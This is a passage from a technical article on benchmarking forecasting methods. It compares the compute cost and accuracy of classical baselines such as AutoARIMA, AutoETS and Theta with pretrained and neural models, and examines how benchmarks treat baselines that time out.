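The waves can only represent a fixed seasonal pattern, which OTexts describes as a minor drawback except for long series. The risk is larger when the pattern drifts, as it is for Theta, whose seasonal factors are also fixed.

### Measured times

Ebrahim and colleagues timed each method on the same 200 seasonal series, each with 96 observations and a period of 12. They ran the classical methods in StatsForecast. The last column below extrapolates their times to 100,000 series at one forecast origin.

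| Method | Hardware | Time per series | 100,000 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | One core | 2.8 ms | 5 minutes |
| Theta | One core | 9.1 ms | 15 minutes |
| AutoETS | One core | 106.7 ms | 3 hours |
| AutoARIMA | One core | 2,369.7 ms | 66 hours |
| TimesFM-3 | One consumer GPU (GTX 1660 Ti) | 24.9 ms | 41 minutes |
| TimesFM-3 | 12 processor threads | 47.1 ms | 1.3 hours |

AutoARIMA accounts for nearly all of the classical models' compute time, taking 22 times as long as AutoETS and 260 times as long as Theta. Its 66 core-hours take 41 minutes on a 96-core machine, about as long as TimesFM-3 takes on one consumer graphics card. With 20 forecast origins, either would take about 14 hours.

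Fitting AutoARIMA to 100,000 hourly series of eight weeks each would take much longer, about 136,000 core-hours, or roughly two months on the same 96 cores. This estimate assumes that the Kalman filter accounts for nearly all of AutoARIMA's time and that the software uses exact likelihoods throughout.

Without a graphics card, the difference between the families is smaller. TimesFM-3 used 12 threads for 47.1 milliseconds per series, or up to 0.57 core-seconds. AutoARIMA uses about four times that amount of processor time, and AutoETS uses about a fifth of it.

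The difference also shrinks on a mixed collection. The four classical methods together took 7.3 minutes on 22 cores for all 7,200 simulated series, compared with 3.2 minutes for TimesFM-3. The classical methods used about 1.3 core-seconds per series, roughly half as much as for the seasonal series in the table. This is probably because seven of the nine simulated processes had no seasonal period, which kept the state vectors short.

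*fev-bench* covers many more kinds of data. Shchur and colleagues ran the statistical models on a machine with 16 virtual cores and the pretrained models on a single A10G data-centre GPU. The median time per 100 series was 20.1 seconds for AutoARIMA, 3.5 for AutoETS and 3.3 for AutoTheta. The pretrained models ranged from 0.2 seconds for TiRex to 109.4 for TabPFN-TS. Only TabPFN-TS and Toto, which took 22.3 seconds, were slower than AutoARIMA. If AutoARIMA kept all 16 cores busy, it used about 3.2 core-seconds per series. This is close to the 2.4 in the simulation, but the match is partly luck because the tasks differ widely in length and frequency.

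Shchur and colleagues gave the statistical models only the last 1,000 observations and capped the seasonal period at 200, which kept their run times down. Even so, the median time depends on the choice of tasks. On a 20-task subset meant to represent the full benchmark, AutoARIMA's median time per 100 series was 95.1 seconds, almost five times its median on the full benchmark, while AutoETS's was 6.2 seconds.

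Which method is faster can also change. CodSpeed, a service that tracks software performance, publishes timings of StatsForecast's own test suite. In that suite, AutoARIMA takes 18 milliseconds and AutoETS takes 410, which makes AutoETS 23 times slower, whereas it was 22 times faster in the simulation. AutoTBATS, a method for series with several seasonal cycles, takes 8.6 seconds. The time per series measured on one collection is therefore an unreliable estimate for another. Timing a few hundred series from the collection itself takes little compute and gives a usable estimate of the total time.

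### When a global model becomes cheaper

A global model costs a fixed amount $F$ to train and then a small amount $c_{\text{global}}$ for each forecast. If $c_{\text{local}}=Mc$ is the cost of a full local search for one series, the two totals are

$$C_{\text{global}}=F+N\,K\,c_{\text{global}},\qquad C_{\text{local}}=N\,K\,c_{\text{local}}.$$

They are equal when the number of series is

$$N^*=\frac{F}{K\,(c_{\text{local}}-c_{\text{global}})}.$$

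With more series than $N^*$, the global model takes less compute. If one local search takes less compute than one global forecast, the local method takes less for any number of series. The formula applies when the forecaster trains the global model once and uses it at all $K$ origins. Retraining it at every origin multiplies $F$ by $K$, so $K$ cancels out of the formula and adding origins no longer favours the global model.

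For the user of a pretrained model, $F$ is only the time needed to load it, which was 2 to 4 seconds for TimesFM-3.

*The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2025) gives a rough figure for the computing time of a network trained on the whole collection. Zanotti forecast a year of daily Walmart sales for the 30,490 series in the M5 competition, using a cloud machine with one GPU and six processor cores. With weekly retraining, the neural forecaster N-HiTS took 21,969 seconds in total, or about seven minutes for each of the 52 rounds of training and forecasting.

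The table combines these values of $F$ with the local times measured on 96-month series, assuming six cores for the local methods and one origin.

| Local method | Time per series on six cores | Break-even with TimesFM-3 ($F$ = 4 seconds) | Break-even with N-HiTS ($F$ = 7 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 395 ms | 11 series | 1,100 series |
| AutoETS | 18 ms | None: local always cheaper | 24,000 series |
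| Theta | 1.5 ms | None: local always cheaper | 280,000 series |

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the times come from different machines and different data. The M5 series that Zanotti used have more than 730 daily observations, so local fits to them would probably take longer and the break-even numbers would be lower. Training time also varies with the data. On VN1, which contains weekly online sales of 15,053 products, N-HiTS took 1,251 seconds for a year of weekly retraining, or about 24 seconds a week. Using that time would divide the numbers in the last column by about 17.

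In *fev-bench*, most collections are too small for training a network to save time. Only 12 of the 100 tasks have more than 1,000 series, and Shchur and colleagues refitted the networks at every origin, so each extra origin added another training run. The median time per 100 series was 664 seconds for PatchTST and 1,114 seconds for DeepAR, which is 33 and 55 times AutoARIMA's median. All three ran on the same type of 16-core machine, and running the networks on a GPU would have narrowed the difference.

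### Reducing the cost of local fitting

The simplest way to save time is to run many fits at once. The fits are independent, so 96 cores finish nearly 96 times faster than one, although the number of core-hours stays the same. Compiled code reduces the core-hours. StatsForecast compiles its routines the first time it uses them, but including that step changed the classical timings by less than 10% across 200 series.

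GPUs can fit thousands of ARIMA models in one batch. In the RAPIDS library, every series in a batch has the same orders, and shorter series are padded with missing values at the start. Once the batch is large, running time is still proportional to the number of series, and it rises steeply with $r$. Batching therefore reduces the time per series, but models with long seasonal periods remain slow to fit. Choosing orders automatically takes an extra layer of software, because different series need different orders. NVIDIA's *cuml.tsa.auto arima.AutoARIMA* describes such a layer, with a search similar to R's and a single interface to all the models it selects.

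A GPU can also divide the work within one series. A Kalman filter normally processes observations one at a time, in order. Särkkä and García-Fernández (2025), in *On The Performance of Prefix-Sum Parallel Kalman Filters and Smoothers on GPUs*, test algorithms that process different stretches of time simultaneously and then combine the results. This could speed up the processing of a single very long series. It would help less with a large collection, where processing many series in parallel already keeps every core busy.

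Approximating the likelihood also saves time. RAPIDS can minimise a sum of squared errors instead of running the Kalman filter, which avoids the $r\times r$ matrix. It can also use that quick estimate as the starting point for an exact fit. R's AutoARIMA uses a similar approximation to rank candidate models for long series, which probably affected its choice of model for the US natural gas data.

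Searching for model orders less often usually saves the most compute. With 14 candidates and 20 origins, a full search at every origin takes 280 fits per series. Choosing the orders once and only re-estimating the coefficients at each later origin takes $14+19=33$. If all fits take about the same time, this would cut the AutoARIMA run on 96 cores from 14 hours to about 1.6.

Keeping the coefficients as well and updating only the state takes even less compute. For exponential smoothing, this means applying the level, growth and season equations to each new observation. For ARIMA, it means running the filter once over the new observations. Evaluating all 20 origins then takes little more compute than evaluating one.

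Updating models less often need not reduce accuracy. Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, compared schedules ranging from a full search at every review to no updating at all, on two large sets of monthly and daily series. Intermediate schedules, such as re-estimating some parameters while keeping the form of the model, were at least as accurate as the full search and required much less computation.

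The same saving is possible with global models. Forecasters commonly retrain these whenever new observations arrive, according to *Do global forecasting models require frequent retraining?* (2025). One alternative, described in Nixtla's *incremental forecasting*, is the MLForecast library's update function, which adds the new observations and recalculates the model's inputs without changing its learned parameters.

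Zanotti measured the effect of less frequent retraining on averages of two to five global models. Retraining every two weeks instead of every week reduced computing time by about a third on M5 and by nearly half on VN1. Since this halves the number of training runs, training probably took about two-thirds of the total computing time on M5. Even with no retraining for a year, the point forecasts of the averages chosen for speed were less than 2% worse on M5 and less than 3% worse on VN1. Quantile forecasts on M5 worsened more clearly as retraining became less frequent. Zanotti attributes the small losses in accuracy to stable demand in both datasets, so the losses may be larger on data with sudden changes.

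An evaluator who reduces refitting should do so for both neural and classical models. Retraining a network once a year while repeating the AutoARIMA search every week would overstate the compute the local method needs. The saved parameters must also come from an early forecast origin, or the forecasts will use information from the future.

### When a baseline really cannot run

Authors who call a classical baseline computationally infeasible may mean that the software fails or that they did not want to spend the time. Software does sometimes fail. In R, a seasonal ARIMA model for half-hourly data with a weekly cycle of 336 observations will usually run out of memory, and the exponential smoothing function does not accept that period. Extra cores do not help in either case. However, these limits apply only to one form of the model, and a regression on sine and cosine waves can handle the same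 cycle with a short state vector.

Running AutoARIMA on 100,000 monthly series is slow but feasible. It takes 66 core-hours at one origin, and authors may reasonably decide to use that time for something else. Benchmark organisers make a similar decision when they set a time limit, such as the six hours per task in *fev-bench*. But AutoARIMA's runtime is no reason to leave out Theta and AutoETS, which need 15 minutes and three hours on a single core for the same series. The runtime argument is weaker still for authors who train their own networks on each dataset, because the networks in *fev-bench* typically took more than 30 times as long as AutoARIMA on the same type of machine.

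## Which baselines should a comparison include, and how should they be set up?

The meaning of a win depends on the baseline. Beating seasonal naive shows that a model has some skill, because seasonal naive only copies the last cycle. Beating AutoARIMA, AutoETS and Theta shows that it improves on free software that needs only the series itself. A statistical ensemble, the mean or median of several such methods, is usually harder to beat than any one of them. The remaining useful baseline is a global model without a neural network, such as linear regression or boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). If a network beats AutoARIMA but only ties with boosted trees trained on the same series, its advantage over AutoARIMA probably comes from learning across series, which the trees also do.

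R-bloggers' *A forecast ensemble benchmark* (2018) recommends much the same baselines: naive for financial and economic data, seasonal naive for seasonal data, automatic ETS and ARIMA, Theta, and a simple average of the standard forecasts. Ebrahim and colleagues ran most of these on the official test period of 1,000 long monthly series from M4.

| Baseline | Mean MASE | Reduction from seasonal naive |
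|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | |
| Naive2 | 1.092 | 16% |
| Theta | 1.006 | 23% |
| M4's Comb (three kinds of exponential smoothing, averaged) | 0.982 | 25% |
| AutoETS | 0.966 | 26% |
| AutoARIMA | 0.939 | 28% |
| Mean of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 0.929 | 29% |

A new model that cut seasonal naive's error by 20% would look impressive if that were the only baseline, but it would do worse than every fitted method in the table. The ranking of the methods also changes with the data. Across the 36 combinations of process and length in the simulation, TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16, AutoARIMA in 10, seasonal naive in 4, and Theta, AutoETS and the ensemble in 2 each. An author who runs only one classical method may pick the one that suits the data least.

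The global regression takes more preparation than the local methods because someone has to choose its inputs. Zanotti used pooled linear regression as a reference model for retail sales, with inputs built from past sales, rolling averages, calendar variables, and store and product identifiers. Without such inputs, the regression is a poor test of what a simple global model can do.

### Statistical ensembles and why they work

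*A Simple Combination of Univariate Models* (Petropoulos and Svetunkov, 2020) describes an ensemble that finished sixth in M4 and that later studies have used as a baseline. It fits four models to each series: AutoETS, AutoARIMA, the Dynamic Optimised Theta Model and complex exponential smoothing. Complex exponential smoothing can follow curved trends and does not require a choice between forms with and without a trend. At each step ahead, the ensemble takes the median of the four forecasts (the mean of the middle two) and replaces negative results with zero. On a laptop, the ensemble took 4.5 seconds for a ten-year monthly series, compared with 2.8 for AutoARIMA alone. At that rate, 100,000 series would need about 125 core-hours.

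M4's own Comb benchmark is simpler. It removes the seasonal pattern and averages three kinds of exponential smoothing: simple smoothing, Holt's method (a straight-line trend) and damped smoothing. Suppose all three estimate the level at 100, the two with a trend estimate growth of 2 per step, and damped smoothing cuts that growth by a tenth each step. Ten steps ahead, they forecast 100, 120 and 111.7. These average 110.6, close to the 110 that Theta gives by continuing the trend at half its slope.

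Averaging works because the errors of different models partly cancel. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$. The error of their average has variance

$$V=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{4}.$$

If both standard deviations are 10 and the correlation is 0.6, $V$ is 80 and the standard deviation falls to 8.9, an 11% improvement over either model. Only at a correlation of 1 does the gain disappear. The average can also beat the better model when the other is clearly worse. If the second model's errors are $k$ times as large as the first's, averaging still helps as long as

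$$k<\sqrt{3+\rho^2}-\rho.$$

If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the equal-weight average of their forecasts can beat the better model even when the other model's errors are up to 23% larger. At a correlation of 0.9, that margin falls to 5%, so adding a near-copy of a model achieves little.

Ebrahim and colleagues point out that the mean of several forecasts never has a larger absolute error than its members have on average. This holds however correlated the members' errors are. If the outcome is 100 and two models forecast 110 and 96, they miss by 7 on average, while their mean, 103, misses by 3. If they forecast 110 and 104, both too high, they and their mean both miss by 7 on average. The median can do worse than its members' average. If the outcome is again 100 and three models forecast 100, 110 and 110, the median misses by 10, while the models miss by 6.7 on average.

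In exchange, the median protects against a single extreme forecast. Forecasts of 98, 101, 103 and 160 have a mean of 115.5 but a median of 102. On M4's hourly series, the sMAPE of complex exponential smoothing was 124% higher than that of Petropoulos and Svetunkov's ensemble, and taking the mean of the four forecasts instead of the median would have raised the ensemble's sMAPE by 16%. Over all 100,000 series, the mean was only 0.3% worse on sMAPE and had the same MASE. Each member alone was worse than the ensemble, by 2.6% for the Theta model and up to 8.5% for complex exponential smoothing.

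Neither rule helps much when most of the members fail together. On simulated eight-year series with a drifting seasonal pattern, Theta had a MASE of 2.91, AutoETS 2.41 and AutoARIMA 0.89. The mean of their forecasts scored 1.84, about twice the error of AutoARIMA alone. Taking the median of the three doesn't solve the problem, because when two members miss in the same direction, the median is one of the bad forecasts. Comb is more vulnerable because its three members share one fixed seasonal adjustment. In its worst simulated case, its error was 4.45 times that of the best method, compared with 3.00 for the three-method mean and 2.22 for AutoARIMA. An evaluator should therefore report the members' scores alongside the ensemble's.

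Forecasters disagree about whether to weight the members equally. Zanotti cites the "forecast combination puzzle", the repeated finding that simple averages often beat estimated weights, partly because estimating the weights adds error. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compared 33 ways of combining forecasts on 50 datasets and found that learned combinations did significantly better than simple ones. For a baseline made of standard classical methods, the difference may be small. In *GROEC*, Fiorucci and Louzada (2020) weighted Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA by their accuracy in cross-validation. On the 1,000 M4 series, their forecasts had a MASE of 0.920, against 0.928 for an equally weighted mean of the same three kinds of model. Cross-validation requires refitting every model at several origins, so equal weights are the sensible choice unless the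 author claims to have beaten the best that classical methods can do.

### Matching the baselines to the data

*Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) argues that every deep-learning paper should include classical baselines chosen for the characteristics of its series. The standard methods are poorly suited to some common kinds of data.

With intermittent demand, the right baseline depends on the error measure. In Ebrahim and colleagues' simulation, a sale occurred in 30% of periods and averaged five units, so mean demand was 1.5 units per period but the median was zero. The median minimises the expected absolute error, so a forecast of zero for every period had the lowest MASE at every series length (0.668 to 0.718). The pretrained model TimesFM-3 scored 0.683 to 0.780, and AutoARIMA scored 0.924 to 0.996. Without the all-zero forecast in the comparison, TimesFM-3 would seem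 to have reduced the error by more than a fifth relative to AutoARIMA. Yet a shop that followed either TimesFM-3 or the all-zero forecast would keep running out of stock.

The mean, not the median, minimizes expected squared error. On the scaled root mean squared error, the average of past demand scored 0.692 to 0.744, and TimesFM-3's median forecast scored 0.774 to 0.806. Averaging TimesFM-3's deciles lowered its error to 0.694 to 0.760, so most of its deficit came from using the median rather than the mean of its forecast distribution. A comparison on intermittent series needs the all-zero forecast, the historical mean and a Croston-type method as baselines, plus the historical deciles if it evaluates probabilistic forecasts.

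Hourly data often have a daily and a weekly cycle. Seasonal naive with a weekly period repeats both, so it is a stronger baseline than seasonal naive with a daily period wherever weekends differ from weekdays. Fitted options include regression on sine and cosine waves; TBATS, which extends exponential smoothing to several cycles; and ARIMA fitted after decomposition has removed the seasonal patterns. *Two-Step Meta-Learning for Time-Series Forecasting Ensemble* (2020) includes TBATS and decomposition with ARIMA in its pool of 22 models. Petropoulos and Svetunkov modelled only the weekly cycle in M4's hourly data, and suggest that models with several cycles might have improved their results, especially at longer horizons.

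If the network receives prices, promotions or holidays, at least one baseline should receive them too. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the network or the extra information produced the gain. ARIMA can use such variables through a regression, and *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) describes an extension of exponential smoothing that handles them. Boosted trees take them as additional inputs. Running the network once without the external variables also helps to separate the two effects.

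Comparisons on series with short histories should include both seasonal naive and the fitted methods, because the better choice depends on how strong the seasonality is. Seasonal naive easily beat the automatic methods on the simulated two-year seasonal series. But when Ebrahim and colleagues cut the real M4 series to their last 24 months, AutoARIMA (1.175), AutoETS (1.129) and the three-method mean (1.096) all beat seasonal naive (1.306). Many of the real series have strong trends, which seasonal naive ignores.

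This problem is more common with weekly data, since one yearly cycle takes 52 observations. *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020) includes Theta as a non-seasonal model for series shorter than one full cycle. A global regression has an advantage on these short series because it can learn the yearly pattern from longer series in the collection.

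### How setup makes the same method weak or strong

Two papers can both report "ARIMA on M4" and have run quite different baselines. Petropoulos and Svetunkov set the seasonal period to 7 for daily data, 52 for weekly and 168 for hourly. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (Olivares, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) lists 1 for daily, 1 for weekly and 24 for hourly. A period of 1 removes the seasonal terms from the model. If an evaluator also uses the period in the denominator of MASE, changing it alters every model's score.

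Users can make this choice without noticing if they leave a software default unchanged. The aeon documentation page *SCUM*, which describes a Python version of Petropoulos and Svetunkov's ensemble, gives a default seasonal period of 1. A user who does not change it gets a non-seasonal ensemble, even for monthly data.

Limits on AutoARIMA's order search can make a wrong seasonal period more damaging. AutoARIMA in StatsForecast considers at most five non-seasonal autoregressive terms, so with a period of 1, a daily series gets no separate coefficient for the value seven days earlier. Olivares and colleagues set the search space according to the frequency of the data for this sort of reason. Wider limits are less useful for short series, where it is already difficult to choose among the orders AutoARIMA considers.

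Some software tests each series for seasonality and ignores the period if the test finds none. The Theta function in R works this way, and *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026) relies on it for its monthly forecasts. Ebrahim and colleagues tried such a test on series with randomly drawn parameters. The test needs three full cycles, so it treated every two-year series as non-seasonal. On series from the seasonal ARIMA process, seasonal naive's MASE rose from 1.09 to 4.26. AutoARIMA's stayed at 2.30, because it fits no seasonal terms to two years of data even without the test. The ratio of AutoARIMA's error to the best method's still fell from 2.1 to 1.6, because the strongest baseline had become weaker.

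The classical methods were given the seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 received only the raw series. To check whether this put TimesFM-3 at a disadvantage, Ebrahim and colleagues gave it the month of the year as an extra input. Its error rose in seven of eight cases, so the missing information does not explain why AutoARIMA did better on longer seasonal series.

Automatic forecasting software can choose a non-seasonal model even when the seasonal period is set correctly. On the simulated two-year series, AutoARIMA never chose a seasonal model and AutoETS rarely did. With four years of data, both chose seasonal models for at least 98% of the series. An evaluator can count how many series received a seasonal model before looking at forecast errors, and a share near zero on monthly sales data is a clear warning.

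The length of history matters more for some methods than for others. On the M4 sample, AutoARIMA's MASE fell from 1.019 with 48 months of history to 0.979 with 96 and 0.939 with the full history, typically about 280 months. Theta's stayed between 1.003 and 1.011. Capping the history at eight years to save time would therefore raise AutoARIMA's error by 4% and leave Theta's almost unchanged. But Petropoulos and Svetunkov suggest that dropping data from before a structural change could have improved their forecasts, as long as enough remained to estimate the parameters.

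Different implementations of the same method can also give different results. The largest discrepancy that Ebrahim and colleagues found was for AutoETS on eight-year series, where StatsForecast's error was more than twice R's. On the other seven combinations of seasonal process and length, the two versions of AutoETS were within 10% of each other. Neither library was consistently more accurate. AutoARIMA's largest gap was on two-year series, where R's error was 2.87 and StatsForecast's was 2.28.

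That failure was detectable without test data, because StatsForecast's fit had a much lower likelihood than R's fit of the same model form. Refitting a few hundred series in a second library and comparing the likelihoods would expose such a problem. Authors should also state the version and exact recipe of each baseline. Olivares and colleagues, for instance, use Petropoulos and Svetunkov's name for an ensemble that takes the mean of the four forecasts instead of the median.

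### Preprocessing

Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models*, tested how much preprocessing affects a model's score. They ran 11 models on the 29,000 quarterly, weekly, daily and hourly series of M4, using every combination of four optional steps: ordinary differencing, seasonal differencing, scaling to zero mean and unit variance, and a Box-Cox transformation, which evens out the size of fluctuations much as taking logarithms does. This gave 16 pipelines and about 5.1 million runs. They reversed each transformation before scoring the forecasts.

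The table gives the MASE of nine of the models. The last column uses the single pipeline that worked best for each model across the whole collection.

| Model | No preprocessing | Scaling only | Best single pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| ETS | 2.25 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| ARIMA | 2.35 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| Linear regression (global) | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.27 |
| XGBoost, boosted trees (global) | 2.75 | 3.71 | 2.16 |
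| Multilayer perceptron | 31.88 | 4.86 | 2.21 |
| N-BEATS | 4.65 | 4.86 | 2.53 |
| PatchTST | 2.77 | 2.66 | 2.48 |
| Chronos-2, pretrained on synthetic data | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.09 |

Without preprocessing, the worst model in the table has 14 times the error of the best. With a suitable pipeline for each, the gap shrinks to 21%. Much of the apparent difference between models came from whether they had preprocessing built in. ARIMA differences the series itself and PatchTST normalises its inputs, while linear regression and boosted trees use the values as given. If a series keeps rising, these values soon leave the range seen in training, and differencing largely removes the problem. A benchmark that only scales its data, as many do, will therefore understate how good a simple global baseline can be.

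Too much preprocessing can ruin a good baseline. With the Box-Cox transformation and both kinds of differencing, the error rose from 2.25 to 27 for ETS and from 2.22 to about 30,000 for Theta. Many of the series are not seasonal, so the extra differencing mostly added noise, and reversing the Box-Cox transformation then magnified the errors exponentially. Even scaling can change which models the software considers, because it produces negative values, which rule out the multiplicative forms of ETS. Excluding those forms may be why ETS improved slightly here, but it could hurt accuracy on series whose seasonal swings grow with their level.

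The study's headline gains of about 27% to 87% greatly overstate what a forecaster could achieve, because they come from choosing the best of the 16 pipelines for each series after seeing the results. Suppose that under every pipeline a series' error is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The average error is 2, but the lowest of 16 independent draws is almost always 1, an apparent gain of 50% even though no pipeline is better than another. The best single pipeline also benefits from hindsight, but far less, because it has to work across all 29,000 series.

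The results from Galindo Padilha and colleagues do not establish which architecture is best. They kept the hyperparameters fixed and gave the trained models short inputs, such as four quarters or seven days, which probably held back the larger networks. Quarterly series make up 83% of the collection, so the averages are weak evidence about performance on hourly data.

### Default, frequency-aware and expert baselines

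Classical and neural models should receive comparable tuning effort, because comparing a carefully tuned ARIMA with an untuned network is as unfair as the reverse. Specifying that monthly data have a yearly cycle doesn't count as tuning, since it is part of using a model properly and involves no search for settings that lower the error.

A default baseline is forecasting software run with its settings unchanged. Beating it shows that the new model is better than what a user would get without adjusting those settings. This can be useful in practice, especially for pretrained models, whose appeal is that they need little setup. However, beating a default baseline doesn't show that classical methods are less accurate, because the default may be a non-seasonal model even when the data are seasonal.

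A frequency-aware baseline follows rules that the evaluator fixes in advance and applies to every series. The rules set the seasonal period from the sampling interval, switch to sine and cosine waves or a decomposition when the period is long, and use seasonal naive when there are too few cycles to fit a seasonal model. They can be written in a few lines of code without looking at the test data. Most papers claim that their model is more accurate than classical methods on a large collection of series, and supporting that claim requires a baseline at least this strong.

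Pretrained models also need careful setup. Olivares and colleagues had to choose Moirai's context lengths and patch sizes (the number of consecutive observations the model reads as one unit) by hand, because its automatic rule often gave extremely poor results. Reporting those results would have made Moirai look much worse than it is.

An expert baseline uses models, weights and history windows that a specialist has selected by testing them on earlier data. A paper that claims to beat the best classical forecasts needs such a baseline, and should run a comparable search for its own network. On the 1,000 M4 series, AutoARIMA scored 0.939, Fiorucci and Louzada's weighted ensemble 0.920 and the most accurate competition entry 0.889 (lower is better). A network scoring 0.91 would beat AutoARIMA and the weighted ensemble but not the best entry.

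Published competition forecasts are convenient expert baselines. Specialists made them before the outcomes were public, so researchers proposing a new model do not have to tune the baselines themselves. However, these forecasts exist only for older public datasets, which may be in a pretrained model's training data.

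## What do benchmarks do when a baseline does not finish?

Benchmarks that run AutoARIMA on large collections need a rule for the datasets where it runs out of time. *GIFT-Eval* and *fev-bench* replace the missing result with that of seasonal naive, as did the first evaluation of the pretrained model Chronos in 2024. The paper introducing TACTiS, a neural network that forecasts many related series jointly, switched to a much simpler ARIMA model. *Can Time Series Forecasting Be Automated?* (Sreedhara and Vanschoren, 2024) compares AutoGluon, a library that trains and combines many forecasting models automatically, with single methods from the sktime library. Its results tables show "Timeout" for runs that did not finish.

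| Evaluation | Time limit for statistical models | History used | If a model does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GIFT-Eval* | One day per dataset, 96 cores | 1,000 observations | Seasonal naive's results |
| *fev-bench* | Six hours per task, 16 virtual cores | 1,000 observations, seasonal period capped at 200 | Seasonal naive's score |
| Chronos | A fixed allotment | 1,000 observations for AutoARIMA, 2,500 for AutoETS and Theta | Seasonal naive's score |
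| TACTiS | 30 minutes per series for AutoARIMA | All | ARMA(1,1) for that series |
| Sreedhara and Vanschoren | One hour per dataset | All | "Timeout", and no place in the main ranking |

*GIFT-Eval* allows one day on 96 cores, or 2,304 core-hours, while *fev-bench* allows six hours on 16 virtual cores, or 96 core-hours. The same AutoARIMA run could therefore count as finished in *GIFT-Eval* and as a failure in *fev-bench*. At one forecast origin, 96 core-hours are enough for about 145,000 monthly series at 2.4 core-seconds each, or about 70 eight-week hourly series with a weekly cycle at an estimated 1.4 core-hours each.

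Both benchmarks apply the time limit to a whole dataset or task. If AutoARIMA has fitted 990 of 1,000 series when time runs out, it gets seasonal naive's score for all 1,000. The TACTiS developers avoided this by limiting the time per series, so one slow series did not affect the others. They also used the fallback when AutoARIMA's fitted values were not finite, or when too few of its simulated futures were plausible.

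Their fallback was a weak one. ARMA(1,1) has one autoregressive term, one moving-average term, no differencing and no seasonality. With $\mu$ for the long-run mean and $\phi$ for the autoregressive coefficient, its forecast is

$$\hat y_{T+h}=\mu+\phi^{\,h-1}\left(\hat y_{T+1}-\mu\right).$$

If $\phi$ is 0.9, less than a tenth of the forecast's initial distance from the mean remains after 24 steps. One of the five TACTiS datasets was solar power output at ten-minute intervals, so a day is 144 steps. A forecast that settles at the mean misses the difference between day and night. AutoARIMA's error on this dataset was 0.994, compared with 0.678 for exponential smoothing, and fallbacks may explain part of that gap.

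Time limits usually affect neural networks less than models fitted to each series separately. The Chronos developers stopped training several of their networks after four hours, but a network stopped early can still forecast every series, whereas AutoARIMA has no forecast for a series it has not reached. Neural models fail in other ways, though. In *fev-bench*, DeepAR failed on three tasks because its training produced invalid numbers, and TabPFN-TS ran out of memory on one. The Chronos developers did not run LLMTime, which forecasts with a general language model, on some large datasets because the road-traffic data alone would have taken 92 hours on eight GPUs.

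### How substitution changes the score

On a substituted task, the method's error divided by seasonal naive's is exactly 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so each substitution pulls the skill score towards zero. If a method fails on a share $f$ of the tasks, its reported skill score and its score on the finished tasks are related by

$$S_{\text{reported}}=1-\left(1-S_{\text{finished}}\right)^{1-f},\qquad S_{\text{finished}}=1-\left(1-S_{\text{reported}}\right)^{1/(1-f)}.$$

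Shchur and colleagues report that AutoARIMA failed on four of 100 tasks and had a skill score of 21.3% on scaled quantile loss. Its score on the other 96 is therefore $1-0.787^{1/0.96}$, or 22.1%. If the missing tasks resembled the rest, the substitutions lowered AutoARIMA's score by 0.8 percentage points.

Replacing failed runs with seasonal naive results raises the score of a method that is worse than seasonal naive. AutoETS scored −26.8% with three failures and would have scored about −27.7% without them. The next table applies the formula to higher failure rates.

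| Share of tasks that failed | Reported score if finished tasks average 40% | If they average 22.1% | If they average −27.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.0% | 22.1% | −27.7% |
| 4% | 38.8% | 21.3% | −26.5% |
| 10% | 36.9% | 20.1% | −24.6% |
| 20% | 33.5% | 18.1% | −21.6% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 11.7% | −13.0% |

In the Chronos benchmark, AutoARIMA produced no score on five of the 15 datasets that Chronos had also seen in training: M4's monthly and hourly series, 15-minute electricity use, half-hourly smart-meter readings and half-hourly taxi trips. When seasonal naive's scores replace the five missing ones, AutoARIMA's weighted quantile loss is 12.4% lower than seasonal naive's. On the ten datasets AutoARIMA finished, it is 18.0% lower.

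The four missing *fev-bench* tasks may not have resembled the other 96, so a range is more informative than a single corrected score. AutoARIMA's overall skill score would have been 23.5% if it had halved seasonal naive's error on all four tasks, and 19.1% if it had doubled that error. The boosted-tree models CatBoost and LightGBM scored 23.0% and 21.0%, so AutoARIMA could rank above both, between them or below both.

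The four missing tasks do not explain why AutoARIMA trails the neural models. DeepAR had the lowest score among the neural networks and pretrained models, at 29.1%. To match it, AutoARIMA would have needed an error 93% lower than seasonal naive's on each of those four tasks.

Substitution also lowers the win rate, because the failed method ties with seasonal naive and loses to every model that beats seasonal naive. Seasonal naive's win rate is 19.6%. If AutoARIMA's win rate on its four failed tasks is also 19.6%, excluding them would raise its overall win rate from 41.4% to about 42.3%.

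### Failures cluster in large and high-frequency collections

AutoARIMA timed out on 13 of 38 datasets in Sreedhara and Vanschoren's comparison. The tasks it fails to finish are unlikely to be a random sample, because its running time depends on the number of series, their length and their seasonal period.

| Frequency | Datasets | AutoARIMA timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, quarterly, monthly or weekly | 20 | 3 |
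| Daily | 9 | 3 |
| Hourly | 6 | 6 |
| Half-hourly or finer | 3 | 1 |

The three timeouts in the first row occurred on M4's yearly, quarterly and monthly collections, which have between 23,000 and 48,000 series each. The hourly collections have far fewer series. One of them, pedestrian counts in Melbourne, has only 66, but these cover up to eleven years. On the two remaining high-frequency datasets, AutoARIMA failed for reasons other than running out of time.

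Some timeouts probably came from the software setup. M4's yearly collection has 23,000 short series with no seasonal cycle. With the series spread across the test machine's 16 processor cores, one hour allows 2.5 seconds per series. That is more than AutoARIMA needed for a 96-month seasonal series in Ebrahim and colleagues' timings, and a yearly series should take far less. The software probably fitted the series one at a time, which leaves only 0.16 seconds for each.

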